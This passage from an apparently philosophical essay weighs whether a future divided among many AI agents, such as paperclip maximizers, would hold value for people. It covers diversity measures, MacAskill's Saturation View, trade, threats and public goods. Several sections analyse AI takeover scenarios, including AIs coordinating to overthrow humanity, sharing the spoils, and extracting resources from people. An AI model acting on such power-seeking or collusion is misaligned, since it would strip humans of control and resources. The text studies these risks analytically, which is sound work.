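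Averaging makes little sense for some factors. People who are happy but not free gain nothing from the freedom of strangers in another galaxy. Averaging is more promising for diversity, because a universe can be diverse even if each of its parts is uniform.

### Measuring variety

The simplest measure of variety is the number of kinds of thing, but it ignores how much of each kind there is. A universe divided into 100 equal parts, each full of a different product, contains 100 kinds. So does a universe in which one agent holds 90% and 99 others share the rest, though a traveller there would see mostly one product.

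A measure based on Shannon entropy takes the shares into account. If p₁, p₂, … pₙ are the shares, the effective number of kinds is

exp(−p₁ ln p₁ − p₂ ln p₂ − … − pₙ ln pₙ).

This number is 100 for a hundred equal shares and about 2.2 for the universe with one dominant agent, so that universe is only slightly more varied than one split evenly between two products.

Neither measure accounts for how similar the kinds are, and most people see little difference between a staple and a paperclip. Suppose similarity is scored from 0 for things with nothing in common to 1 for identical things, and any two different products score 0.9. In a universe divided equally among a hundred products, 1% is identical to a given staple and 99% is 0.9 similar to it, so the average similarity is 0.901. The effective number of kinds is 1/0.901, or about 1.1.

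| Universe | Kinds | Effective number | Effective number if products are 90% similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 equal parts | 100 | 100 | 1.1 |
| One part of 90%, 99 parts sharing the rest | 100 | 2.2 | 1.02 |

Livermore (2024), in *Valuing Diversity*, prefers an index by Martin Weitzman that adds up the distances between members of a collection. It starts with any member, repeatedly adds whichever remaining member is closest to those already included, and sums the distances. An ant and a monkey therefore count as more diverse than two species of ant. If any two kinds of office supplies are 1 unit apart, a hundred kinds score 99. A paperclip and a coral reef would score 100 if they were 100 units apart. But the index ignores quantities, so adding a single staple to a galaxy of paperclips would raise the score as much as adding a galaxy of staples.

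To use any of these measures, we have to decide what to count. A patchwork of office supplies may contain a hundred kinds of object but no experiences, so the result depends on whether we count objects or experiences.

### Varied experiences

Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026) is a draft in which MacAskill sets out a theory he is developing with Christian Tarsney. It begins with a problem for theories that judge a population only by how many lives it contains and how well each life goes. A universe of excellent and very different lives seems better than one of the same size in which everyone is a copy of the first universe's best-off person. But raising everyone in the varied universe to the best-off person's level of well-being should improve it. The improved universe would then have as many people at each level of well-being as the universe of copies, so these theories must rank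 them equally. It follows that the universe of copies is better than the original varied universe.

MacAskill avoids this result by giving each additional copy less value. He places every possible kind of experience on a map, with similar kinds close together. Each good experience adds value at its own place and in a small area around it, but adds less where more value has already accumulated. The value of the universe is the total across the map. In a simplified version with nine places, a universe with one kind of experience can never score above 6, however many copies it contains, while a varied universe can approach 9.

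He supports the idea partly by asking what people would want within a single life. Most people offered a very long life would choose many wonderful experiences over repeating the best one, even if they could never get bored. He also points out that the first *David* seems worth more than any replica of it.

The theory greatly changes the worth of a patchwork of minds that have no sense of boredom. Suppose 100 of them divide the universe, each replays a different experience, and the experiences are too different to light up the same places. In one of the draft's formulas, x units of well-being give a brightness of x/(x + 1). If the universe contains 10,000 units in equal parts, each kind of experience has a brightness of about 0.99, and the total is about 99. A sole ruler that put all 10,000 units into one experience would get less than 1. The original formula for a divided universe would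 miss this gain because it adds up worth region by region.

The patchwork is still far from the best possible universe. Forethought's draft suggests that covering nearly the whole map would take trillions of trillions of different forms of life or experience, and that 100 would cover almost none of it. Katja Grace had earlier replied to Yudkowsky that specifying something better than one endlessly repeated experience doesn't seem very hard. But in a reply to readers of *The Saturation View*, MacAskill says that if his theory is right, an excellent future is still a very narrow target. On his theory, even a great diversity of joyful lives would achieve only a small fraction of the possible value if all of them were recognizably human.

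The theory assigns no value to office supplies that nobody experiences. A staple has no well-being, so a galaxy of staples adds nothing, and neither do a hundred galaxies of different supplies. The draft counts experiences by default but leaves room for satisfied preferences, which would place the value in the agents' success rather than in the objects they make. If a paperclip maximizer were better off for getting its paperclips, even without feeling anything, then a hundred maximizers that got a hundred different things might have a hundred different kinds of well-being.

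Livermore calls his own theory heteric welfarism, from the Greek for "different". It holds that the variety of experiences matters, as well as how good they are and how fairly they are distributed. He imagines a society that sends frozen embryos to other stars, a million to each ship. It can build many more ships if they all carry copies of the same million embryos. He stipulates that copying produces more total well-being and that the colonists don't mind having copies elsewhere. Anyone who still thinks copying is worse in some way values diversity of experience for its own sake.

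The philosopher G. E. Moore thought an exceedingly beautiful world would be better than the ugliest possible one, even if nobody lived in either. Livermore sees no moral difference between them, because worlds matter only through somebody's experience. By the same reasoning, a lifeless mixture of paperclips and staples is no better than paperclips alone.

### Objections to valuing variety

The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that moving from a universe of copies to a varied one makes some people's lives worse and nobody's life better. MacAskill replies that variety is a feature of the whole pattern, and that a rule against accepting such a change would also exclude any value in art or nature beyond what people get from them. He compares it to choosing a varied life, in which some moments are worse than the best possible moment. Critics can answer that a person who lives a varied life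 remembers and enjoys the contrast, but nobody lives in more than one part of a patchwork. MacAskill's reply is most convincing to people who already think the boundaries between persons don't matter much.

Livermore raises a problem about fairness. If a doctor can save either a few members of a rare culture or the same number of people from a large, uniform one, valuing diversity gives a reason to save the people from the rare culture. He thinks equal respect for persons might outweigh that reason. He is more willing to count diversity when the choice is about who will come into existence, as it would be for most of the minds in a divided universe.

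Suffering is harder to account for. If all experiences counted towards diversity, replacing someone's ordinary happiness with an unusual agony might improve a universe. Livermore therefore counts variety only among good experiences and treats suffering as equally bad whether it is common or rare. Forethought's draft treats good and bad alike by default, so additional suffering of a familiar kind adds less and less harm. A maximizer with a billion identical guards in pain could then add another billion with little added harm. MacAskill calls the treatment of very bad worlds the strongest argument against his theory. But letting suffering add up without limit brings back other results he wants to avoid, such as giving up a near-certain utopia to prevent a tiny chance of even greater suffering.

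The size of what repeats also matters. Livermore describes three people who each have experiences X, Y and Z, in that order. He then rearranges the same nine experiences so that one person has X, Y and Z, another has X, Y and Y, and the third has X, Z and Z. The second arrangement contains more kinds of life but no more kinds of experience. Livermore thinks whole lives are the natural unit, while MacAskill leans towards experiences. A commenter on MacAskill's reply suggests that copying an improved Earth over and over might not be obviously worse than a more varied universe. If that is right, people mind repeating one moment much more than repeating a rich world, and a maximizer's territory could be uniform but still very valuable if it made whole civilizations.

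The same commenter notes that in an infinite and sufficiently varied universe, every possible kind of experience may already exist in endless numbers, in which case nothing the agents did could improve it. MacAskill had accepted in the draft that people may live in such a universe. He suggests using a number system that includes infinitely small quantities, so that each further good experience would still add some value.

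### Diversity for its own sake

In *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity* (2026), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel makes the broader claim that diversity in general is valuable in itself, even if it makes nobody happier and nobody is there to admire it. He asks readers what they would hope exists on a planet on the far side of the galaxy that they will never see or affect. He expects them to prefer life to bare rock, reefs and rainforests to microbes alone, and beings who disagree about art and ethics to beings who share every opinion. Schwitzgebel admits that he has stated this view vividly instead of arguing for it, and that he has no argument against someone who would prefer the rock.

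Everything Schwitzgebel hopes to find on the hidden planet is alive, and much of it thinks. Few people would care much whether the planet held only paperclips or equal heaps of paperclips, staples and thumb-tacks. People's reactions to his planet are therefore evidence that they value variety among living things, but not among lifeless objects.

Schwitzgebel's claim may apply better to the agents themselves. A hundred maximizers that want a hundred different things have more diverse values than a single ruler does, and he explicitly counts diversity of ethical values as worth having. But he excludes Nazis, hopes that the beings on his planet will not fight genocidally, and defends diversity only within the bounds of reasonable disagreement. An agent that would turn every living thing into staples is hard to fit within those limits.

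One of Schwitzgebel's readers raised a related doubt. If one answer to a moral question is right and the other wrong, it seems odd to hope that some people will act on each. The outsider is in a similar position if she thinks all the maximizers are wrong about what matters. She may like that they disagree, but she would presumably give up that variety for a single agent that was right.

### Whether rivalry weakens optimization

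One hope Carlsmith considered is that rivalry might keep agents from optimizing so intensely that their values diverge from the outsider's. The example of happiness and freedom shows what is wrong with this. An agent that cares only about happiness devotes all its resources to it, so its region is worth zero to someone who values h × f. Suppose its rivals force it to divert a tenth of those resources to weapons. Freedom still gets nothing, so the region is still worth zero. If that tenth had gone to freedom instead, the region would be worth 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, or 36% of the best possible value.

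Rivalry might do more good by keeping agents busy. An agent in a race has less time to search for remote possibilities and may rely on familiar methods. Among those, the ones that best serve its goal are similar to the ones that best serve the outsider's. Total and average utilitarians who had to feed and defend their people might govern similarly while the danger lasted. Once their borders were secure, they would have billions of years to search, so rivalry would only delay the divergence. It wouldn't help with a paperclip maximizer, which makes nothing the outsider wants even under pressure.

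Rivals might also agree to leave some territory untouched as a buffer between them. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention environmentalist and suffering-focused views on which it might be best to keep most of the universe as a permanent nature reserve. Someone with such a view could value the buffer more than anything else in the patchwork, though most other people would see little value in it.

### What friction between agents produces

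Carlsmith's other hope was that agents who "rub up against each other" might create something healthier than any of them would alone. Human competition often works this way, but largely because firms compete for customers, who pay for what they want. Maximizers might trade in a similar way, with a staple maximizer making paperclips for a neighbour in return for metal. This would give both agents more of what they already wanted, but the outsider has nothing to offer either of them, so neither has a reason to make anything for her.

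The remaining possibility is that the rivalry produces something the outsider values as a by-product. Rivals need minds that can keep watch, plan and negotiate, and those minds might live in ways she values. This is the most promising possibility, because the agents would create such minds without sharing any of her goals. Under both the Saturation View and heteric welfarism, a varied population of guards would have extra value, provided the guards had good experiences.

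The value of this depends on what the outsider wants. If her goal is linear and defence takes 1% of a galaxy, the guards give her at most about 1% of what the galaxy could have been worth. She gets that much only if the guards' lives are as good as lives can be, and a paperclip maximizer has no reason to make them so. If her goal is bounded, 1% could be plenty, because a single star system of flourishing people might take her more than halfway to her limit.

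A bounded goal can also make her very sensitive to misery. Moorhouse and MacAskill examine views on which good things and bad things add up separately, each with diminishing effect. Suppose a star system of flourishing takes the outsider at least halfway to her upper limit, and she gives equal weight to the same amount of misery. About 10²² stars are within reach, so if just one part in 10²² of their resources went to misery, that would equal a whole star system of it, and she would lose at least half of the greatest value she could have had. The patchwork's worth to her would therefore depend almost entirely on how the guards felt, and hardly at all on what they were guarding.

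## Holding a share of a divided world

The case against the patchwork has so far assumed that nobody in it shares the outsider's values, but some of the agents might. If a single agent will rule the universe and there is a 10% chance that it shares her values, she has a 10% chance of getting everything. If many agents will divide the universe and one in ten of them shares her values, she can count on about a tenth of it.

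### A chance of everything or a certain share

Suppose the whole universe is worth 1 to her and getting none of it is worth 0. If her goal is linear, a 10% chance of the whole and a certain tenth are each worth 0.1, so the number of rulers makes no difference to her. If value instead rises with the square root of the share, the chance is still worth 0.1, but the certain tenth is worth √0.1, or about 0.32. She would then prefer a divided universe unless a sole ruler had more than about a 32% chance of sharing her values.

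In practice, the share would be less certain than this. If ten agents divide the universe equally and each has an independent 10% chance of sharing her values, there is a 35% chance that none of them does. The table shows what each prospect is worth for four kinds of goal.

| Her goal | 10% chance of everything | Certain 10% share | Ten agents, each with a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value rises with the square of the share | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
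| Linear | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Value rises with the square root of the share | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| Fully satisfied by 1% of the universe | 0.1 | 1 | 0.65 |

With a hundred agents, the chance that none of them shares her values falls to about 1 in 38,000. But this assumes that the chances are independent. Dividing power protects her only against mistakes that differ from agent to agent. If one training method produced all the agents, they might all share her values or all lack them, and her odds would then be the same as with a single agent.

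Powerful agents could decide to share for similar reasons. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) describes two great powers that each control 10 units of resources. Each has an even chance of winning 10,000 units, and the loser will be left with 1. Both care about the order of magnitude of what they own, so a rise from 1 unit to 100 is worth as much to them as one from 100 to 10,000. The gamble is therefore only as good as a guaranteed 100 units, while an even split would give each power 5,000. Even a power with a 90% chance of winning would accept half, because its gamble is only as good as a guaranteed 4,000 units or so.

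The two powers have to make this deal before either knows it will win, because a power that knows it will win has nothing to gain by sharing. A linear maximizer doesn't mind risk, so it wouldn't want insurance against losing at any stage and would share only to avoid the destruction that fighting causes.

### Whether many agents are safer for humanity

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that humanity should prefer many superintelligences to one. If each has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values, about a tenth of a large population will act as humanity's advocates, whereas a sole ruler has a 90% chance of not sharing those values. The advocates may not need a majority, because small states often gain influence by joining coalitions and humanity might do the same. For example, if two hostile blocs each held 45% of the resources, both would have reason to seek the support of the friendly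 agents holding the other 10%.

They worry that many agents might fight long, fruitless wars, with humanity as a civilian casualty. They accept that if such wars are likely enough, it could be safer to gamble once on a sole ruler, but they still tentatively judge that having many agents is safer.

How much risk of war is acceptable depends on what a person wants. Suppose the friendly tenth could protect humanity unless a ruinous war broke out. Since a sole ruler gives humanity a 10% chance of survival, someone who cares only about survival should prefer many agents if the chance of such a war is below 90%. Someone with a linear goal should prefer the sole ruler if there is any chance of such a war, because even without a war, a guaranteed tenth of the universe is worth only as much to them as a 10% chance of all of it.

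*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) gives one reason to expect war. It conjectures that some conflict is unavoidable if even one agent doesn't expect to lose by seizing power, because its attempt could start an arms race or a confrontation that draws in the others. If each of fifty agents had an independent 5% chance of being in that position, there would be a 92% chance that at least one was. However, the paper's formal results cover only one AI facing one human authority. Additional agents also change whether an attack would be worthwhile, since an agent that could defeat humanity alone might expect to lose against a coalition.

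Carlsmith adds that AIs must share what they win if they have to seize power together. Suppose a hundred linear maximizers have a 50% chance of overthrowing humanity, would divide the universe equally if they succeeded, and would get nothing if they failed. Each can expect 0.5% of the universe on average, whereas a single maximizer with the same chance could expect 50%. A guaranteed offer of slightly more than 0.5% might therefore win over any one of the hundred, although its partners could offer it a larger share to stay.

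Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the assumption that one AI in ten would be friendly. In *What if there are lots of different AIs?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they agree that if developers could make one AI in ten good, the good ones might strike a deal that secured a tenth of the universe for people. But they think developers are nowhere near able to do this, because developers grow AIs through training and can't reliably instil the complicated goal of caring about people in the right way. They argue that a thousand AIs that all wanted slightly different strange things would help people no more than one would. Friendly assurances from a young AI wouldn't be enough, because people would do well only if keeping them happy, healthy and free were the most efficient way for the AI to get what it wanted once it was powerful.

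The strength of this reply depends on how unlikely success is. If each AI has an independent one-in-a-million chance of having the right values, there is about a one-in-a-thousand chance that at least one of a thousand AIs does. Someone with a linear goal gains nothing from the extra AIs, because her expected share is a millionth either way. Someone who needs only a small part of the universe is about a thousand times more likely to get it, but she will still almost certainly get nothing. But if each AI has a one-in-a-hundred chance, a thousand AIs will almost certainly include several that succeed. Owen Cotton-Barratt, in a comment on *Value fragility and AI takeover*, suspects that value is only somewhat fragile, and so that more attempts help a good deal.

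Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume the 10% figure for a thought experiment and do not offer it as an estimate. The two sides therefore disagree much more about how often training will succeed than about what would follow if it succeeded 10% of the time.

### Trading with a small share

Someone with a small share may be able to trade it for much more of what she values. In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a multi-millionaire who wants every Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar. He has a tiny fraction of the world's wealth, but he could buy most of the coins because most of their owners would rather have his money.

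Trade works best between parties that want different things. Suppose one group would be almost fully satisfied with a comfortable utopia in the Milky Way, while another wants as much total well-being as possible. If the first group takes the Milky Way and the second takes every other galaxy, both get nearly everything they want. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the groups might reach this arrangement even if one started with far fewer resources than the other.

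Different attitudes to risk make similar deals possible. Suppose a linear agent owns one secure galaxy, while an agent that needs only one galaxy has a claim to ten distant ones. There is a 50% chance that aliens have already settled all ten. The linear agent values the claim at five galaxies, so it will trade its secure galaxy for the claim. The other agent also gains, because its chance of getting the galaxy it needs rises from 50% to 100%. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) predicts that people whose goals have diminishing returns will trade away most of their resources to people with linear goals in this way.

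The outsider could benefit if few of the other holders had linear goals. Moorhouse and MacAskill guess very roughly that if 0.1% of people have altruistic goals of the right kind, they will make up about 1% of the people with roughly linear goals. If everyone started equally rich and the people with linear goals bought almost everything from the rest, the altruists' share of resources would grow from 0.1% to about 1%.

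Linear agents can gain much less from cooperating. Suppose a lover of pleasure and a lover of wisdom each own half of the universe. They could create a society that was both blissful and wise, but even if it satisfied both perfectly, each would get only twice what it could have achieved alone. Forethought points out that a hundredfold gain would require a single use of resources that was nearly ideal for a hundred different value systems, which probably doesn't exist in most cases.

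Agents with similar goals may gain the least from trade. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's example, Annie and Bob both care about worship but believe in different gods, and no act of worship serves both. Either of them could probably make a better deal with Claudia, who cares mainly about the environment. A paperclip maximizer and a staple maximizer are in the same position as Annie and Bob, because both want wire and neither wants the other's product. They can still gain by exchanging regions that suit one product better than the other.

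Trade also depends on people being free to use what they have bought. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that under majority rule, the majority could ban an activity that only a minority values. An outsider with a tenth of the universe might then be unable to do what she most wanted with it. Someone who starts with no resources and has no advocate among the agents has nothing to trade.

### Goods that every holder values a little

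Linear agents can gain much more from cooperating if they share even a weak interest. Forethought calls something a "moral public good" if many people want it to exist for moral reasons, such as relief for the poor in distant countries. Everyone who values it benefits when it exists, no matter who pays for it.

Suppose 1,000 holders each own one unit of resources. Each values a unit spent on its own project at 1, on anyone else's project at 0, and on a common good, such as new civilizations of flourishing people, at 0.01. If each holder funds its own project, each gets a value of 1. If they all fund the common good instead, each gets 1,000 × 0.01 = 10. In Forethought's example, a million people value the common good a thousandth as much as their own projects, and cooperation gives each of them a thousand times as much value.

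With the numbers above, holders gain from the deal only if more than 100 of them join, and at exactly 100 they break even. A sole ruler with all 1,000 units would spend them on its own project, because that is worth 1,000 to it and the common good is worth only 10. Forethought sees this as a reason to distribute power widely, provided the holders can coordinate.

Coordination is difficult because each holder does better if only the others contribute. If 999 contribute and one keeps its unit, it gets 9.99 + 1 = 10.99 instead of the 10 it would get by contributing. If they all reason this way, nobody contributes and each gets 1. Governments deal with this by taxing people. Forethought hoped that very capable agents could solve it with voluntary contracts, but found it surprisingly hard to stop free riding. An agent might even change its own goals so that it no longer valued the common good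 and had no reason to contribute.

Agents that reason in similar ways might avoid the problem, because none of them could expect to keep its own unit while the others contributed theirs. Oesterheld describes such a case, in which civilizations never communicate. Even a sole ruler might then contribute to the common good, if it valued what such agents would produce and believed that enough of them existed beyond its reach.

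The deal also depends on people's preferences. People today seem to spend a fairly fixed fraction of their income on charity, however much good each dollar does. Holders who behaved this way wouldn't contribute more if others matched their contributions. Smaller groups might also prefer narrower goods. A billion nationalists who value their nation's benefit at 1% of their own projects gain more by funding it together than by joining ten billion people to fund something they value at 0.01%. And the outsider might think a common good worthless or harmful. Forethought's examples are vast nature reserves and excessive punishment of wrongdoers.

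Pure paperclip and staple maximizers have no moral public good, because each places no intrinsic value on any amount of anything but its own product. They might both contribute to a project that protected both products, such as preventing vacuum decay (a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would destroy everything it reached), but each would value the project only for saving its own product.

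A small shared interest could change the outcome completely. If 1,000 maximizers all had the same 1% interest in flourishing people and could enforce a deal, they would devote the whole universe to flourishing people and make no paperclips or staples. People would get ten times as much as they would if a tenth of the agents fully shared human values and the rest didn't share them at all. But the maximizers would need nearly the same idea of flourishing. If their ideas differed and value fragility applied to those differences, each would see the others' contributions as almost worthless and go back to making its own product.

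### Threats

In Moorhouse and MacAskill's example of a threat, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. She could commit to mistreating many animals unless Bob gives her resources for purposes he considers worthless. Whether he gives in or refuses, he will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without Alice.

A few threats could cancel the value of a large share. Suppose an outsider controls a tenth of the universe and uses it perfectly, which is worth 0.1 to her. Suppose also that, by her standards, a given amount of resources can do a hundred times as much harm as good. If other agents use 0.1% of the universe to carry out threats against her, she loses 0.001 × 100 = 0.1, the full value of her share. She might lose nearly as much even if nobody carried out a threat, because she would have reason to give up almost her whole share to prevent that harm.

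Someone who cares about suffering is much more vulnerable to extortion than a narrow maximizer is. The worst possible world for a paperclip maximizer is one without paperclips, so a rival can threaten to take or destroy its paperclips but can't create anything it would consider worse than nothing. If the victim cares about suffering, the rival can also threaten to create it. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that people with good values may also be less willing to make threats, so extortion could gradually transfer their resources to agents with fewer scruples.

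The outsider could commit never to give in, but a rival might commit to the threat first, as in the commitment races described earlier. The parties might also fail to agree on a legal system that prevents threats, or fail to maintain one. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that very little public writing exists on the problem, partly because people worry that learning about threats makes threats more likely.

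They conclude that if even a small but meaningful fraction of resources goes to carrying out threats, trade is likely to secure most of the possible value only for people with bounded goals who let good things offset bad ones and don't give the bad much more weight. If the parties could prevent such threats, trade would probably do so for everyone with a bounded goal. People with linear goals would still probably miss most of what they wanted, unless the same resources could serve both their goals and other agents'.

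### Respect for other agents' territory

Some agents might leave others a share because they think they should. One reader of Carlsmith's essay pointed out that a world of many agents has boundaries, with each agent optimizing strongly in some places and hardly at all in others. An agent might endorse this arrangement on reflection, want others to control their own parts of the future, and even help them strengthen that control. It could still optimize intensely, because others' autonomy would be one of its goals. Such values wouldn't be fragile, because agents with slightly different values would still leave one another room. The reader was less sure that respect for autonomy would survive reflection.

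Matthew Barnett, in another comment on *Value fragility and AI takeover*, compared an entirely selfish person with the rest of humanity, who have very different values and are millions or billions of times more powerful. They could easily kill him and take everything he owns, but they usually let him keep a tiny fraction of the world's resources and live as he likes because of laws, moral norms and respect for other people. Barnett hopes that AIs with very different goals would treat humans the same way.

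Carlsmith describes a more general attitude he calls niceness, which means giving some weight to how well things go by another agent's standards. That weight may be too small to change what the nice agent does. Carlsmith says he might wish every ant well but never act on it, because he has too many other priorities. Even if a nice agent did set aside a billionth of the reachable universe for a linear maximizer, the maximizer would get only a billionth of what it wanted. The same share would give people far more than they need to live well, since a billionth of 10²² stars is 10 trillion stars.

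A pure paperclip maximizer isn't nice in this sense, because it gives no weight to anyone else's standards. One star is a trivial part of its resources, but it could still turn that star into paperclips, so it will leave the star to people only if it expects to end up with more paperclips that way.

A superintelligence might leave people a share of resources if they were useful to it. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) models a superintelligence that seeks resources and can trade with people or steal from them. It cooperates if they can credibly punish theft. Even if they can't, it may limit what it takes when it has a long-term stake in their future. For example, suppose people produce 100 units a year if it takes 40, but stop producing if it takes everything. Taking everything yields 100 units once, while taking 40 a year yields 120 by the third year. This reason for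 restraint disappears if machines could produce more with the same land and energy. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that they could, because they think people are almost never the most efficient way to achieve an AI's goals.

Competition between AIs could increase what they offer people. In a model from *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026), people can work with only one of several AIs. If that AI can produce 100 units with their help and each of the others can produce 90 without it, the AIs will compete for people's help until the winner offers them 10% of its output. That leaves the winner with 90 units, the same as the others. But copies of one model might bargain as a single party instead of bidding against each other. The offer also shrinks as AIs need people less. If the others could produce 99.9 units without help, people would get 0.1%.

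AIs that gave people resources out of concern for them would face the free-rider problem again, because each would prefer that another AI gave instead. Those that gave less would also grow faster. According to the same paper, if AIs grow in proportion to what they keep and even one cares too little about people, the human share eventually falls until people are no better off than before AI. However, the pressure against very small gifts would be weak, as it would be against a narrow goal that takes very few resources to keep.

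Maximizers might also support a general rule against seizing territory because even an agent that is stronger than its neighbours today might meet a stronger one later and need the rule's protection. Cotton-Barratt similarly suggests that when many agents live together, each wants the others to behave considerately, so they reward those that do and penalize those that don't. This explains why an agent would respect others that could reward or punish it, but not why the agents would extend the rule to people who could do neither. Barnett's selfish person is protected by laws that most other people want for their own safety. A hundred maximizers could be just as strict about one another's borders and still give people no rights, as human property law protects landowners but not the ants on their land.
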